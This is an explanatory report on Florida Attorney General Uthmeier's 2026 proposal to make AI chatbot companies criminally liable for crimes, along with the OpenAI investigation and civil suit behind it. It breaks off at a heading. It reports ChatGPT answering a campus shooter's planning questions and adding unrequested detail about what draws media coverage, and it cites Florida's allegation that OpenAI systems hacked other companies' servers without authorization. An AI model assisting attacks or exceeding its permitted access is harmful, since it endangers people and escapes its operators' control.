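# Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties on AI chatbot companies: what became of it in the Legislature

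## Where the proposal stands, and how a Florida bill becomes law

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for a state law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI chatbots take part in crimes. His office had not drafted the law when he announced the proposal, and no news coverage had reported a filed bill by 6 December 2026. The Florida Legislature opens its next regular session on 2 March 2027, and neither chamber can vote on such a bill before then unless someone calls a special session.

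A chatbot is a program that answers a user in conversation. The chatbots at issue, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on AI language models.

In September, the day after Uthmeier announced the proposal, WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that the legislation did not yet exist on paper. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), also from September, found that his office had released no full text. The lack of news about a bill since then is weaker evidence that none has been filed, because a legislator can file one without an announcement and reporters can miss it. Still, Fox 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier announced the proposal at a Tampa press conference beside the head of the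 state police agency. It would be odd for his office to then let a bill be filed quietly.

### Uthmeier and his office

The attorney general is Florida's chief legal officer, but he cannot introduce legislation. He represents the state in court, brings civil lawsuits on its behalf and sits in the state Cabinet. His office also includes a statewide prosecutor, who handles crimes that span more than one judicial circuit. State attorneys, elected by the voters of each circuit, handle most other criminal cases.

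Ballotpedia's *James Uthmeier* lists Uthmeier as chief of staff to Governor Ron DeSantis from 2021 to 2023 and again from 2024 to 2025. In August 2023 he began managing DeSantis's campaign for the 2024 presidential nomination. DeSantis appointed him attorney general in 2025, so until November 2026 he held the office without having won an election for it.

Uthmeier had no opponent in the Republican primary, according to WLRN's *The Florida Cabinet races are set for November* (2026). In the general election on 3 November, he beat the Democrat José Javier Rodríguez, a trial attorney and former state senator who had served in the Biden administration. Rodríguez had pledged to investigate Uthmeier's part in the scandal over Hope Florida, a welfare initiative of the DeSantis administration. Payne (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* that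 a grand jury had put Uthmeier at the center of the scandal. Uthmeier won a four-year term (Brutus and Staletovich, *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*, 2026).

The election result matters here because it means Uthmeier will still be in office when legislators meet. He announced the proposal eight weeks before the vote, when he could easily promise tough legislation and nobody could yet expect bill text. A drafted bill with a sponsor would be better evidence of how hard he means to push.

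### From filing to signature

Uthmeier's lawyers may write an entire bill, but only a member or committee of the Florida House or Senate can introduce it. In practice he needs two legislators, because supporters of a measure usually file a matching bill, called a companion bill, in the other chamber so that both chambers can work on it at once. House members send their bill requests electronically to House Bill Drafting, as Florida Politics explained before the 2026 session.

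After a bill is filed, the House speaker or Senate president refers it to one or more committees in that chamber. Each committee can amend the bill, approve it, vote it down or take no action on it. The bill must get through all of its committees before the full chamber takes it up.

A Senate bill on chatbots from the 2026 session shows that a bill can be formally introduced and still die without a recorded vote (Florida Senate, 2026). The sponsor filed it on 7 January. On 16 January it was referred to three committees: Commerce and Tourism, then the Appropriations Committee on Criminal and Civil Justice, then Rules. The Senate formally introduced it on 22 January. Its history has no further entries until 13 March, when it "Died in Commerce and Tourism," the first of the three committees.

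Bills that clear their committees need a place on the floor schedule. In the Senate, a small group sets the special order calendar, the list of bills for senators to take up on a given day. The Florida Senate's *Meeting Notice* (2026) for one of the group's meetings that February lists the Rules chair, the majority leader and the minority leader as members. The state constitution requires a bill to be read on three separate days, though two-thirds of a chamber can vote to allow readings on the same day. Members vote on the bill at its third reading, and a simple majority passes it.

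The bill then goes to the other chamber. If a companion bill has already cleared the committees there, members can usually take up the first chamber's bill in its place and save weeks. If they amend the bill, it returns to the first chamber, because both chambers must pass the same text.

Finally, the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law after seven days, or after fifteen if the Legislature has adjourned in the meantime. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

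### How a bill fails without a vote

The speaker and the president hold much of their power at the early steps, which the public sees least. They refer bills to committees and choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills to hear. Sexton (2026), in *Speaker Designate Sam Garrison names committee chairs*, reported that the incoming House speaker had picked the chairs for his whole two-year term a week before he became speaker. A speaker who dislikes a bill can send it to a chair who will not schedule it, or to so many committees that time runs out, without any member having to go on record against it.

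Either presiding officer can do this alone. Support from the Senate and the governor does not help a bill that the House never hears. In 2026, DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, a consumer-protection measure, stalled in the House under then-Speaker Daniel Perez, who preferred to leave AI rules to the federal government, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

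Delay is enough to kill a bill because Florida does not carry unfinished bills over to the next year. If a bill has not passed both chambers when the session ends, a sponsor who wants to try again must file a new one and start from the first committee. For Uthmeier, the choice of sponsor matters almost as much as the bill's text. A committee chair or a member close to the speaker can get a hearing that a less influential member may wait for all spring.

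### The 2027 calendar

Under the state constitution, the Legislature meets each year for sixty consecutive days. In odd-numbered years the session opens on the first Tuesday after the first Monday in March. In 2027 that is 2 March, the date also given on the Florida Senate's website. The *Advocacy* page of BioFlorida, the state's life-sciences trade group, lists the Senate deadlines that follow from that date.

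| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2026 | The new Legislature holds its one-day organization session |
| 5 January 2027 | DeSantis leaves office |
| 2 March 2027 | The regular session opens; Senate deadline for filing bills, at noon |
| 17 April 2027 | The Senate begins sending each bill it passes straight on to the House |
| 20 April 2027 | Last day for regularly scheduled Senate committee meetings |
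| 30 April 2027 | Sixtieth and last day of the session |

Once the session opens on 2 March, a bill that has to pass three Senate committees has seven weeks, until 20 April, to clear them. The House has to act as well. The two chambers can extend the session only by a three-fifths vote in each.

Committees begin hearing policy bills before the session, during interim committee weeks in Tallahassee. *Fall Interim Committee Weeks*, a 2025 memo by Albritton and Perez, shows that the two presiding officers set the dates together. The weeks for the 2026 session ran from October to December 2025. After an election they come later because the new members have only just taken their seats. For the 2025 session they fell between December and February, according to Gillespie, in *Tallahassee Prepares for Committee Weeks*. The Senate president's office published the schedule for the current round on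 3 August 2026. If a member files a chatbot bill in January, a committee could therefore hear it before the session opens, though neither chamber could pass it before then.

A House sponsor has less time than a Senate sponsor, who has until noon on 2 March 2027. For the 2026 session, which opened on 13 January, House members had to send their bill requests to the drafting office by 21 November 2025, 53 days earlier. The same interval would put the 2027 deadline at about 8 January. The deadline may be earlier, because House leaders proposed rule changes on 17 November 2026 that include earlier filing deadlines. Focal News reported that at least one Democrat objected to the changes. If Uthmeier wants companion bills, he probably has to find a House sponsor by early January.

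The lack of a bill in early December is therefore weak evidence that none is coming. The sponsor of the 2026 chatbot bill filed it six days before that session began. The lack of a bill in the second week of March would be much stronger evidence.

DeSantis, Uthmeier's former employer and the state's most prominent backer of AI regulation, leaves office on 5 January, eight weeks before the session begins. His successor, Byron Donalds, would therefore sign or veto any bill that passes.

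Only a special session could have changed that. The governor can call one, as can the speaker and the president jointly. For a time DeSantis wanted one on Amendment 3, the property tax cut that voters approved in November. Waagmeester (2026), in *DeSantis at peace with no special session on property taxes*, reported that on 2 December he stopped insisting that legislators act before he leaves office. Payne (2026), in *'The ball's in their court'*, described him as leaving the decision to the Legislature. Its leaders would rather wait until March, according to Focal News' *DeSantis Won't Call Special Session on Amendment 3* (2026). A session on property taxes could not easily have taken up a chatbot law, because legislators in a special session may consider only the subjects named in the call unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to add another.

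### The legal terms

Florida already pursues civil liability against AI companies, and the September proposal would add criminal liability. In a civil case, the state or a private party sues for money or a court order and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings charges, must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt, and seeks a conviction and punishment.

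Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Uthmeier filed on 1 June 2026, is a civil case. The AI Bill of Rights was also designed for civil enforcement. The committee version, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), would have let the attorney general's department sue companies under the state's consumer-protection act and collect civil penalties, but such a suit could not have led to a criminal conviction.

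American law has long allowed courts to convict a company itself of a crime, not only the people who work for it. This is called corporate criminal liability. Uthmeier conceded in Tampa that you "can't lock up a company behind bars." Courts instead fine companies, order them to pay victims, or place them under a monitorship, in which a court-appointed outsider supervises the company.

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove what the accused knew, intended or disregarded, a state of mind that lawyers call mens rea. A driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of murder if he did it on purpose or of a lesser homicide if he drove with reckless disregard for life, but has probably committed no crime if he was driving carefully. Proving state of mind is harder with a company, because the prosecutor must first identify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Uthmeier seemed to have this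 in mind when he said that his office was examining the part executives play in how chatbots behave. "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?" he asked, in remarks that WLRN published. The Capitolist reported that his office did not specify what level of knowledge or intent a prosecutor would have to prove.

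## What Uthmeier proposed on 8 September 2026

The September proposal consists of a press release and the remarks Uthmeier made at a press conference in Tampa. The release, which MLex carried in *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), sets out one basic rule, that companies that own, control or distribute AI chatbots should be responsible when those chatbots participate in criminal activity. The further ideas Uthmeier floated at the press conference are the least settled parts of the plan.

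Mark Glass, commissioner of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, appeared with Uthmeier. Glass's published remarks were about criminals who use AI, especially to make child sexual abuse material. He thought legislation might be needed to combat that material, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. No outlet quoted him on criminal charges for the companies that build chatbots, so his appearance is weak evidence that the department wants such a law.

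### Which companies the law would cover

CBS News reported that the law would target companies that own, control or distribute an AI product, as well as those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings. OpenAI fits all of these descriptions for ChatGPT.

It is less clear how the proposal would apply to companies that build on someone else's model. If a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from OpenAI, OpenAI controls the training, while the bank controls the deployment and perhaps some of the safety settings. Under the reported terms, prosecutors could charge either company or both. The word "distribute" might even cover an app store that offers the bank's app.

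State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, a summary of the announcement, gives two versions of the rule. In the first, a business is liable if it owns, controls or distributes the system. In the second, the law applies to companies that own, control, distribute "and profit from" it. Only the first version would cover a university that gives a model away for free. The summary also treats making a system available to Florida users as a kind of practical control, so the law would cover companies with no office in the state.

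It is also unclear whether the law would cover only chatbots. The release is about chatbots, but The Capitolist described a law on "artificial intelligence systems", a much larger class that includes image generators and voice-cloning tools. Uthmeier also said the law could extend to social media companies whose use of AI results in criminal conduct, according to Fox 13 News. He seems to see the proposal partly as a chance to avoid repeating an old mistake. Green's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* quotes him as saying, "For 15 years now big tech companies got a hall pass," before he complained about addictive features and their effect on children.

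### The penalties

Uthmeier named four penalties in Tampa: heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitorship, and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Only the first three appear in The Capitolist's account, State AG Report's summary and Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Suspension was probably mentioned at the press conference but not in the press release. The reporters who covered the press conference qualified this penalty. WLRN wrote "possibly", and Fox 13 News wrote that suspension would apply "in some cases".

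A large AI company would fear suspension most. If a court suspended OpenAI's business in Florida, everyone in the state who uses ChatGPT could lose access to it because of what the chatbot told one criminal. Restitution would change much less, since Florida courts already order most convicted defendants to compensate their victims.

Uthmeier did not say how large the fines would be. Florida's general schedule caps the fine for a first- or second-degree felony at $10,000, unless double the offender's gain or the victim's loss is higher. A $10,000 fine would have little effect on OpenAI. If Uthmeier wants heavy fines, his bill will probably need to set its own fine amounts.

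The reports also differ on what has to happen before a penalty applies. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* said penalties would apply if prosecutors determine that a platform participated in a crime. State AG Report and Fox 13 News instead mention a conviction. These two outlets are almost certainly right, because a prosecutor cannot punish a company on his own finding.

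### Why charge the company

Uthmeier argues that "AI is not a silent tool." He says a chatbot answers questions and walks the criminal through the plan, and that the company that built it "is not a bystander." He reasons that although prosecutors cannot charge a chatbot, they can charge the corporation that designed it, trained it and collected the subscription fee.

He had made much the same argument in April, when he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, a release from the Florida Attorney General's Office. He was relying on existing Florida law. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a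 crime that someone then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree, so the law treats the helper like the person who carried it out.

The comparison with a human helper is incomplete because it doesn't account for intent. A human accomplice is guilty partly because of what he intended, and courts have no settled way to find intent in a chatbot. People at the company can have intentions, but they did not take part in the conversation. A new law would have to either find a guilty state of mind somewhere in the company or impose criminal liability without requiring one.

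Uthmeier's request for a new law also suggests some doubt about existing law. In April he said there was "nothing new" about holding corporations criminally liable, yet he called the OpenAI case "uncharted territory". If he were confident that the existing rule on accomplices covered OpenAI, he would have less reason to go to the Legislature. A new statute could not help that case, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards.

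His remarks about what executives knew were also about the existing investigation. Fox 13 News reported that investigators were also looking into what executives intended by certain designs, and that Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas within a week or so. No outlet reported him saying that the new law would let prosecutors charge executives personally, and every penalty he listed would fall on the company.

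Uthmeier also complained that the shooter's questions should have raised a red flag so that police could make their own threat assessment. This points toward a different law, one requiring companies to report dangerous conversations. None of the reported terms of his proposal includes such a duty, and a company that promptly reported a user could still be liable for having answered him.

### Five verbs for the same trigger

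News outlets gave at least five different descriptions of the conduct that would make a company liable. "Participate in" is the most likely to be the office's own wording, because it appears in the release and in Uthmeier's quoted statement there. He also said "engage in commission of crimes" and "break the law" at the press conference.

"Aid or abet" is more doubtful. FOX 35 Orlando put the phrase in quotation marks, but it based its story on reporting by the News Service of Florida. CBS News's story and WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) are nearly identical, and in both the phrase is the reporter's paraphrase. The three outlets are probably one source. "Facilitate" is a paraphrase used by Green and FOX 35 Orlando, and "contribute to" comes from WLRN's headline.

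Legislators could not treat these verbs as interchangeable. Consider three cases:

1. A man tells a chatbot that he wants to shoot people and asks when a building is busiest. The chatbot answers.
2. A scammer hides his purpose and asks a chatbot for a polite email from a bank about a locked account. He sends it to thousands of people.
3. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a computer that no user told it to attack.

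Florida has alleged something close to the third case. The state claimed that OpenAI's systems had hacked into other companies' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

The table gives the most natural reading of each verb. A bill could define any of them differently.

| Wording | The shooter's question | The scammer's email | The agent's break-in |
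|---|---|---|---|
| "Aid or abet" | Only with proof of intent to help | No | Probably not, since there is no other offender to aid |
| "Facilitate" | Yes | Yes, unless the law also required knowledge | Probably not, for the same reason |
| "Engage in" | Probably not, since the shooter commits the crime | Probably not | Yes, if a program can count as an offender |
| "Participate in" | Yes, on Uthmeier's account | Arguable | Probably |
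| "Contribute to" | Yes | Yes, unless the law also required knowledge | Probably |

"Aid or abet" would be the safest wording for companies, because courts generally require proof that an accomplice meant to help with the crime. It would also add the least to existing Florida law. "Facilitate" and "contribute to" could make a company liable for ordinary, harmless-looking answers. States that punish facilitation can limit it by requiring some awareness. In New York, the helper must believe he is probably aiding someone who intends to commit a crime.

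"Participate in" falls between these, and its meaning is the hardest to predict. It suggests something more active than supplying information, which fits Uthmeier's picture of a chatbot that "picks the hour" and "chooses the place". But a defense lawyer would point out that a chatbot that tells a user when a building is busy has arguably not chosen anything.

### The harms he named

Uthmeier tied the proposal to violent crime, child sexual abuse material, scams and bad medical advice. Of these, violent crime fits the proposal best. Besides the Florida State University shooting, he cited the killing of two University of South Florida students, in which he said someone had asked ChatGPT about where to dispose of bodies.

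The other harms fit a law on chatbots less well. Glass said that criminals use AI to clone voices and to write viruses and malware, including criminals with little or no experience making such tools. Whether the law would cover a voice-cloning program depends on the definition, which Uthmeier has not supplied. In March, DeSantis had already signed a law raising the penalty for people who use AI to create child sexual abuse material. The September proposal would also penalize the company whose system produced the image.

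Uthmeier wants the Florida Board of Medicine, which regulates the state's doctors, to help address medical advice from chatbots. CBS News reported that he would work with the board on rules about chatbots and the unlicensed practice of medicine, while WLRN reported that he would call on the board to investigate. He said that people had followed chatbots' recommendations and suffered as a result, but the published accounts give no numbers or case details. This part of the plan could proceed separately from the criminal bill.

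Uthmeier has also pointed to chatbots that encouraged users to take their own lives. Florida makes it a crime to deliberately assist a suicide, but encouragement may not count as assistance. If it doesn't, there would be no crime for the chatbot to participate in.

Fox 13 News reported only one private citizen's story from the press conference, that of Melissa Sims, a nurse consultant. She said that police arrested her in January 2025 because of a screenshot of a fake text message, and that nobody checked the original. She fought the case for months before it was dismissed. Her complaint was mostly about how investigators handle evidence, which criminal penalties for AI companies would do little to change.

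### What was missing, and what came later

The proposal had no text, bill number or named sponsor. Uthmeier said he had spoken with several interested lawmakers, but the coverage does not name them.

The gaps in substance matter more. FOX 35 Orlando noted that it was unclear how prosecutors would determine that a platform had "participated" in a crime, what legal standard would apply to the company, and how the law would fit with existing state and federal law. It also asked how companies could tell lawful use from unlawful use while protecting privacy and free speech. Several other terms were absent from the published accounts:

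- which crimes would count, and whether minor ones would
- the size of the fines and the length of a suspension
- whether a company could defend itself by showing that it had reasonable safeguards
- whether local state attorneys could bring charges, or only the statewide prosecutor in Uthmeier's office

The most serious gap in Uthmeier's outline is that it doesn't say what state of mind prosecutors would have to prove. A chatbot with many millions of users will sometimes help a criminal, however careful its maker is. Prosecutors could bring few cases if they had to prove that executives knew of a specific danger and ignored it, but if they had to prove nothing about the company's knowledge, almost every large chatbot company would eventually commit a crime. The outline is compatible with either law, so a legislator who supports it has not yet committed to much.

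No revised or restated version of the proposal from his office had appeared in news coverage by 6 December 2026. His next prominent move against OpenAI was in court. On 28 September he sought a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new AI models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. A judge can grant that request without new legislation.

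## The OpenAI investigation and lawsuit behind the proposal

Uthmeier bases his argument for the September proposal mainly on two attacks in Florida in which, he says, the suspect consulted ChatGPT. His office is investigating OpenAI over both attacks and is suing the company in a separate civil case. As of 6 December 2026, no news outlet had reported criminal charges against OpenAI, and no court had decided whether the company did anything wrong in either matter.

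### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six other people, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with several counts of murder and attempted murder. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) gave his trial date as 19 October 2026, but Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, reported in September that the trial had moved to June 2027. Until a jury convicts Ikner, his part in the shooting is also an allegation, although Uthmeier presents it as fact in both his press release and the complaint.

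Investigators say Ikner used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The Capitolist reported that, according to the attorney general, Ikner asked about firearms and ammunition, when the campus was active, and where large numbers of people would be. WLRN reported that he also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Lawyers in his case have put more than 200 AI messages into evidence.

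Nobody seems to dispute that these conversations took place, but there is disagreement about how to characterize ChatGPT's answers. The complaint quotes several of them, taking the quotations from a federal lawsuit that a victim's widow filed in May rather than directly from the chat logs that state prosecutors had reviewed. None of the quoted answers urges Ikner to attack anyone, but at least one went beyond the question. Asked about the number of victims, ChatGPT also described other features of a shooting that affect how much coverage it gets.

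OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told NPR that the chatbot gave factual answers with information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage illegal activity. She also said the company contacted law enforcement after the shooting to share information about the account and was still cooperating.

Her defense works better for each answer taken alone than for all of them together. Many people have an innocent reason to ask how a handgun works or when a student union is busy, but very few have one for asking both and then asking how many deaths would make the news. If a person looked these things up in different places, no one else would see all the questions, but OpenAI held all the messages. That is a good argument that the company should have had a system to catch the pattern, but a much weaker one that anyone there meant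 to help him.

### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced his first inquiry into OpenAI, a civil one, in a video on 9 April 2026, after news that Ikner had used ChatGPT. WFSU (2026) reported that he also raised concerns about self-harm and the company's international data practices. On 21 April he announced a criminal investigation by the Office of Statewide Prosecution, while the civil inquiry continued. According to Michigan Public, he said prosecutors who had read the chat logs told him they would bring a murder charge against a person who had given the same answers.

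The prosecutors then subpoenaed OpenAI. The list that the Florida Attorney General's Office published asks for:

- policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026
- policies on cooperating with police and on reporting past, present or future crimes, over the same period
- organizational charts and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, as of three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
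- the company's public statements about the shooting

The prosecutors already had Ikner's conversations and did not request them in the list. They wanted to know what rules OpenAI had and who was in charge of them. This fits Uthmeier's statement at the time that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what." If individuals knew that such events might happen and still put profit first, he said, "then people need to be held accountable."

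Failing to do what one "should have done" is usually a matter for a civil negligence suit. What someone "knew" is closer to what a murder prosecution needs, but much depends on what exactly they knew. OpenAI's staff surely knew that some of their hundreds of millions of users were dangerous. The complaint mentions Matthew Livelsberger, who used ChatGPT to help plan the January 2025 explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Prosecutors could argue that this gave OpenAI a specific warning three months before the Florida State shooting, though the warning would have been about attackers in general, not about Ikner.

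The prosecutors' case would be much stronger if OpenAI's systems had flagged Ikner before the shooting, as they reportedly did with the alleged shooter in a Canadian case. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people, by Michigan Public's count. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier. Michigan Public, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company's systems had flagged the account's posts and that employees considered alerting police before the company decided against it. OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to police. Published accounts of the Florida State case describe no comparable warning about Ikner before the shooting, but the subpoenas could uncover one.

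In April, Uthmeier said he would decide whether to charge OpenAI after seeing the inquiry's findings, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). He had announced no decision by 6 December, so the theory behind his proposal remains untested in any criminal court. More than seven months without charges is not strong evidence that the case is failing, since investigations of large companies often take years.

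### The University of South Florida killings

Uthmeier widened the investigation in April to cover the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon. News coverage in September still described Hisham Abugharbieh as the suspect and reported no trial date.

The public evidence about ChatGPT is thinner in this case. The Capitolist reported an allegation that the suspect asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and possessing a firearm, and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot. The June complaint gives a different list, including disposing of bodies and changing a car's identification number. It also makes the stronger claim that the killings were "plotted using ChatGPT" and that the chatbot "advised" him on these subjects, but it quotes none of the chatbot's answers and cites no source for the claim.

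ChatGPT's answers matter more than the suspect's questions. If it explained how to hide a body, Uthmeier's description of a chatbot that takes part in a crime would be plausible. If it refused, the conversations would be evidence against the suspect but little evidence against OpenAI, though they might show that the company should have called the police.

For OpenAI's response, WLRN quoted only a general statement from April, in which the company promised to keep prioritizing safety "while balancing privacy and other civil liberties". Without the conversations, legislators have little reason to treat this case like the Florida State one.

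### The civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier's office sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in state court in Highlands County. The complaint makes ten claims.

| Counts | Legal claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it knew of dangers and hid them |
| 4 | Unfair trade practice based on children's privacy rules | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
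| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | It tested ChatGPT too little, and Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review |
| 7 and 8 | Strict product liability | ChatGPT has a defective design and lacks adequate warnings |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only | The company falsely told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers health and safety across the state |

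The suit is less about the two attacks than its publicity suggests. Of the complaint's 309 paragraphs, about seven describe the Florida State shooting and one describes the University of South Florida killings. Far more concern children, suicide, false advertising and Altman's career. The footnotes mostly cite news articles, academic studies, OpenAI's web pages and lawsuits filed by others. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a party has yet to prove.

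The state wants damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent court orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without parental notice and consent. In Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, Uthmeier said that OpenAI should pay "by opening up their checkbook" and add parental controls. The state concedes in its complaint that OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025, but objects that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. None of the specific orders would require OpenAI to report a dangerous user to the police, and the protections for children would not have applied to Ikner, who was 20.

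OpenAI did not immediately respond when the state filed its suit, according to CoastTV's *OpenAI Lawsuit*. The company has made its clearest defense in three other suits, filed against it in federal court over the Florida State shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that the company asked the court to dismiss all three, arguing that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If judges accept the second argument, the state could lose its two product liability counts, though probably not its claims about advertising. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which one of the plaintiffs says does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

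So far the courts have ruled only on where the state's case belongs. OpenAI moved it to federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the complaint raised a federal question because it relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. On 10 July the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return it to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state's lawyers pointed out that they had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reported that they called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay.

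A federal judge sided with the state and returned its suit against OpenAI to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September, two days after Uthmeier announced his proposal, that the federal court lacked jurisdiction. The judge also found no complete preemption, which exists when federal law takes over a subject so thoroughly that even a state-law claim counts as a federal one. The ruling does not establish that the state's claims are sound, and OpenAI may still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of them.

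The 28 September request for a temporary injunction is part of the same suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). It goes well beyond the June complaint, which did not specifically ask the court to restrict the development of new models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier sought the injunction because, he said, OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. The case tracker *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the matter as under deliberation. No outlet had reported a ruling on the injunction by 6 December.

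### What a new law would add

It is not obvious why Florida needs the September proposal if prosecutors can already charge OpenAI, or what they are investigating if they cannot. Uthmeier was unsure in April whether OpenAI had any criminal liability, and he has not resolved this in public. None of the published accounts quotes him explaining what existing law lacks. The Capitolist described the proposal as a "separate avenue" for criminal liability, but that meant separate from the civil suit, so it doesn't settle whether existing criminal law is enough.

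The investigation can be reasonable even if current law turns out not to apply to the company, because prosecutors can look for evidence of a crime before they know that someone committed one. Their theory is that OpenAI may count as a principal in the shooting because ChatGPT aided or counseled the gunman. On the public evidence, that theory depends on finding a person at OpenAI who knew enough, and the subpoenas appear designed to identify such a person.

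A new law would add the most in cases where no employee is guilty. It could treat the chatbot's conduct as the company's own, so that prosecutors would not have to tie the crime to what any employee knew. Uthmeier probably wants this, since he has repeatedly said that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were human. But he hasn't said that he does, and it would be a much bigger change than the phrase "participate in criminal activity" suggests. If the new law still required a guilty employee, it would mainly add penalties, such as a monitorship or a suspension of business, to cases that prosecutors could perhaps already bring.

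Financial penalties are a weaker reason for a criminal law, because the civil suit could already cost OpenAI a great deal. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted even 100,000 willful violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $1 billion. The state would also not need to prove that anyone intended a crime, because under the consumer-protection act a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

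Legislators will probably have to decide without much help from the courts, because Ikner's trial is set for June 2027, after the regular session ends on 30 April. A criminal charge against OpenAI under existing law would be the most useful development before the session ends. The company would almost certainly ask a judge to dismiss the charge, and the ruling would be the best evidence yet of whether Florida law has a gap for a new law to fill.

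## What a bill would have to settle in law

Florida prosecutors can already charge a company with helping someone else commit a crime. To convict it, they would have to prove that someone at the company meant the crime to happen and that that person's guilt counts as the company's. A bill based on Uthmeier's proposal could keep, loosen or drop these requirements. Looser requirements would let prosecutors convict more companies, but would also make a court more likely to strike the law down.

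### Who counts as an accomplice

Florida's accomplice statute, section 777.011, defines a principal as anyone who commits an offense or who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" it (Florida Senate, *Principal in first degree*, 2024). The statute does not mention intent, and its wording, read alone, might cover a company whose chatbot advised a gunman.

Florida's standard jury instruction sets a narrower rule. *Hayes v. State* (2013), a Florida District Court of Appeal decision, quotes the instruction, under which a helper is guilty only if he had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that he intended to help the crime and that did help. The defendant, appealing a robbery conviction, had challenged a different part of the instruction, so the judges had no dispute about intent to settle, but they did find that the instruction matched the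 statute.

An accomplice case against OpenAI looks weakest on intent. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) compares AI developers to the defendant in *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that knowingly helping them was not a crime, because he did not intend to further their business and had no special stake in it. Sheppard, who works in criminal defense, expects developers to make the same argument.

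*Lauria* is a California ruling and does not bind Florida courts. The court also confined its rule to misdemeanors, leaving open whether a supplier who knows that a customer is planning a serious felony can be guilty on that knowledge alone. Even if knowledge were enough, prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI knew about Ikner's plan.

### Whose guilt counts as the company's

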